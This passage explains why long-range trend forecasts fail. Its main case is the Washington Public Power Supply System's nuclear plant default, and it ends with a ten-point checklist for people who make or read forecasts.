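The worst financial failure was in the Pacific Northwest. The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency that built power plants for publicly owned utilities, had begun five nuclear plants. According to Financial History, in June 1976 the head of the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the region's dams, warned utilities that it might be unable to meet their needs by mid-1983 unless they joined in plants 4 and 5. Eighty-eight utilities signed up, agreeing to pay even if the plants were never finished.

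GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, found that Bonneville had contributed to the region's demand forecast and defended it. The SEC's *Staff Report on the Investigation* (1988) describes a "pattern of overestimation" in the forecasts of the region's power needs. Between 1977 and 1981, the Supply System sold $2.25 billion of bonds for two plants, the amount it had originally estimated both would cost. By then one plant was 16 percent complete, the other was 11 percent complete, and their estimated cost was almost $12 billion. The Supply System stopped construction in 1981 and abandoned the plants in January 1982.

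In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's utilities had lacked the authority to sign the agreements. The Supply System defaulted that summer, in what was then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

The forecast was only one cause of the default. The SEC names the court rulings as the direct cause, and the costs would have been a serious problem even if demand had grown as expected. In its own risk analyses in 1977 and 1978, the agency building the plants had found little chance of meeting its budgets. But the utilities signed because they expected a shortage, and an actual shortage would have given them a much stronger reason to finish the plants.

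The region's next power plan, produced by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council in 1983, treated the forecast differently. It included both high and low growth forecasts and a new approach called "options". The idea was to do the cheap, slow early work on a power plant, such as choosing a site and getting licences, and to decide whether to build it only when demand became clearer. The region may never recover the cost of an option, but that cost is far lower than the cost of a half-built reactor.

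### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also fail because people act on it. Craig and colleagues count this as a kind of success, since the warning helped people avoid a problem. In California, the Energy Commission's analysis led to state and later federal efficiency standards, which lowered demand and helped to cancel planned power plants. Older, higher forecasts of demand would have been wrong partly because of these standards.

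In the Northwest the effect was accidental. Bonneville raised its prices severalfold around 1980, largely to pay for the first three nuclear plants, which the utilities had built to meet the forecast demand. Customers responded by using less electricity, which helped keep demand below the forecast.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. The Supply System kept its budgets tight because its managers feared that a larger budget would lead to higher spending.

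A forecaster can excuse any failed forecast by claiming that people heeded the warning. Anyone who claims this should be able to show that the change began after the warning, that it was larger where people heeded the warning, and that the response was large enough to explain the error. The prediction of a wave of teenage killers can't be excused this way, because juvenile murder had begun to decline before the warning. It is better to say beforehand what the forecast assumes about people's response, and to publish a second figure for what would happen if they acted.

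### Checks for a maker or reader of a trend forecast

1. Find out who counted the series and whether the definition changed. The forecast that half of children would be autistic began from clinical records of the 1960s, and Mormon membership in Canada rises in the church's records but falls in the census.

2. Fit the curve to several spans of years and show all the results, or average them. World population in 2100 comes out anywhere from 20 to 48 billion, depending on the years.

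3. Follow the curve past the forecast date and see when it becomes impossible. Stephanie Seneff's line passes 100 percent of boys soon after 2032. Check as well whether the curve can turn down, because the one for the spread of democracy could not.

4. Write down what has to stay the same. Makridakis (1981), in *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy*, complains that statisticians tend to forget that their methods assume constancy. In the Mormon case the list would have included birth rates and the number of converts per missionary, and both fell.

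5. Compare the growth rate with that of similar series. Brazil's growth of 5.2 percent a year was far above the average for all countries, and it did not last.

6. Make the same forecast from earlier dates and publish the errors. Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003), in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, observe that forecasters rarely look back at their old work. Exponential forecasts of world population would have shown the same overshoot every time since 1970.

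7. Use those errors to set the range, because the software's prediction interval is usually too narrow, as it was for the 2020 world population forecast.

8. After publication, check the latest growth rate as well as the total. In 1987 the 1960 population curve still looked nearly right on the total, although its growth rate was already far too high.

9. Ask who wants the number to be high. The Atomic Energy Commission's forecast of electricity demand was also an argument for building nuclear plants.

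10. Before spending money, work out what it would cost if growth were half the forecast rate, and see whether the decision can wait or proceed in stages. The utilities that signed up for plants 4 and 5 had agreed to pay whatever happened to demand.
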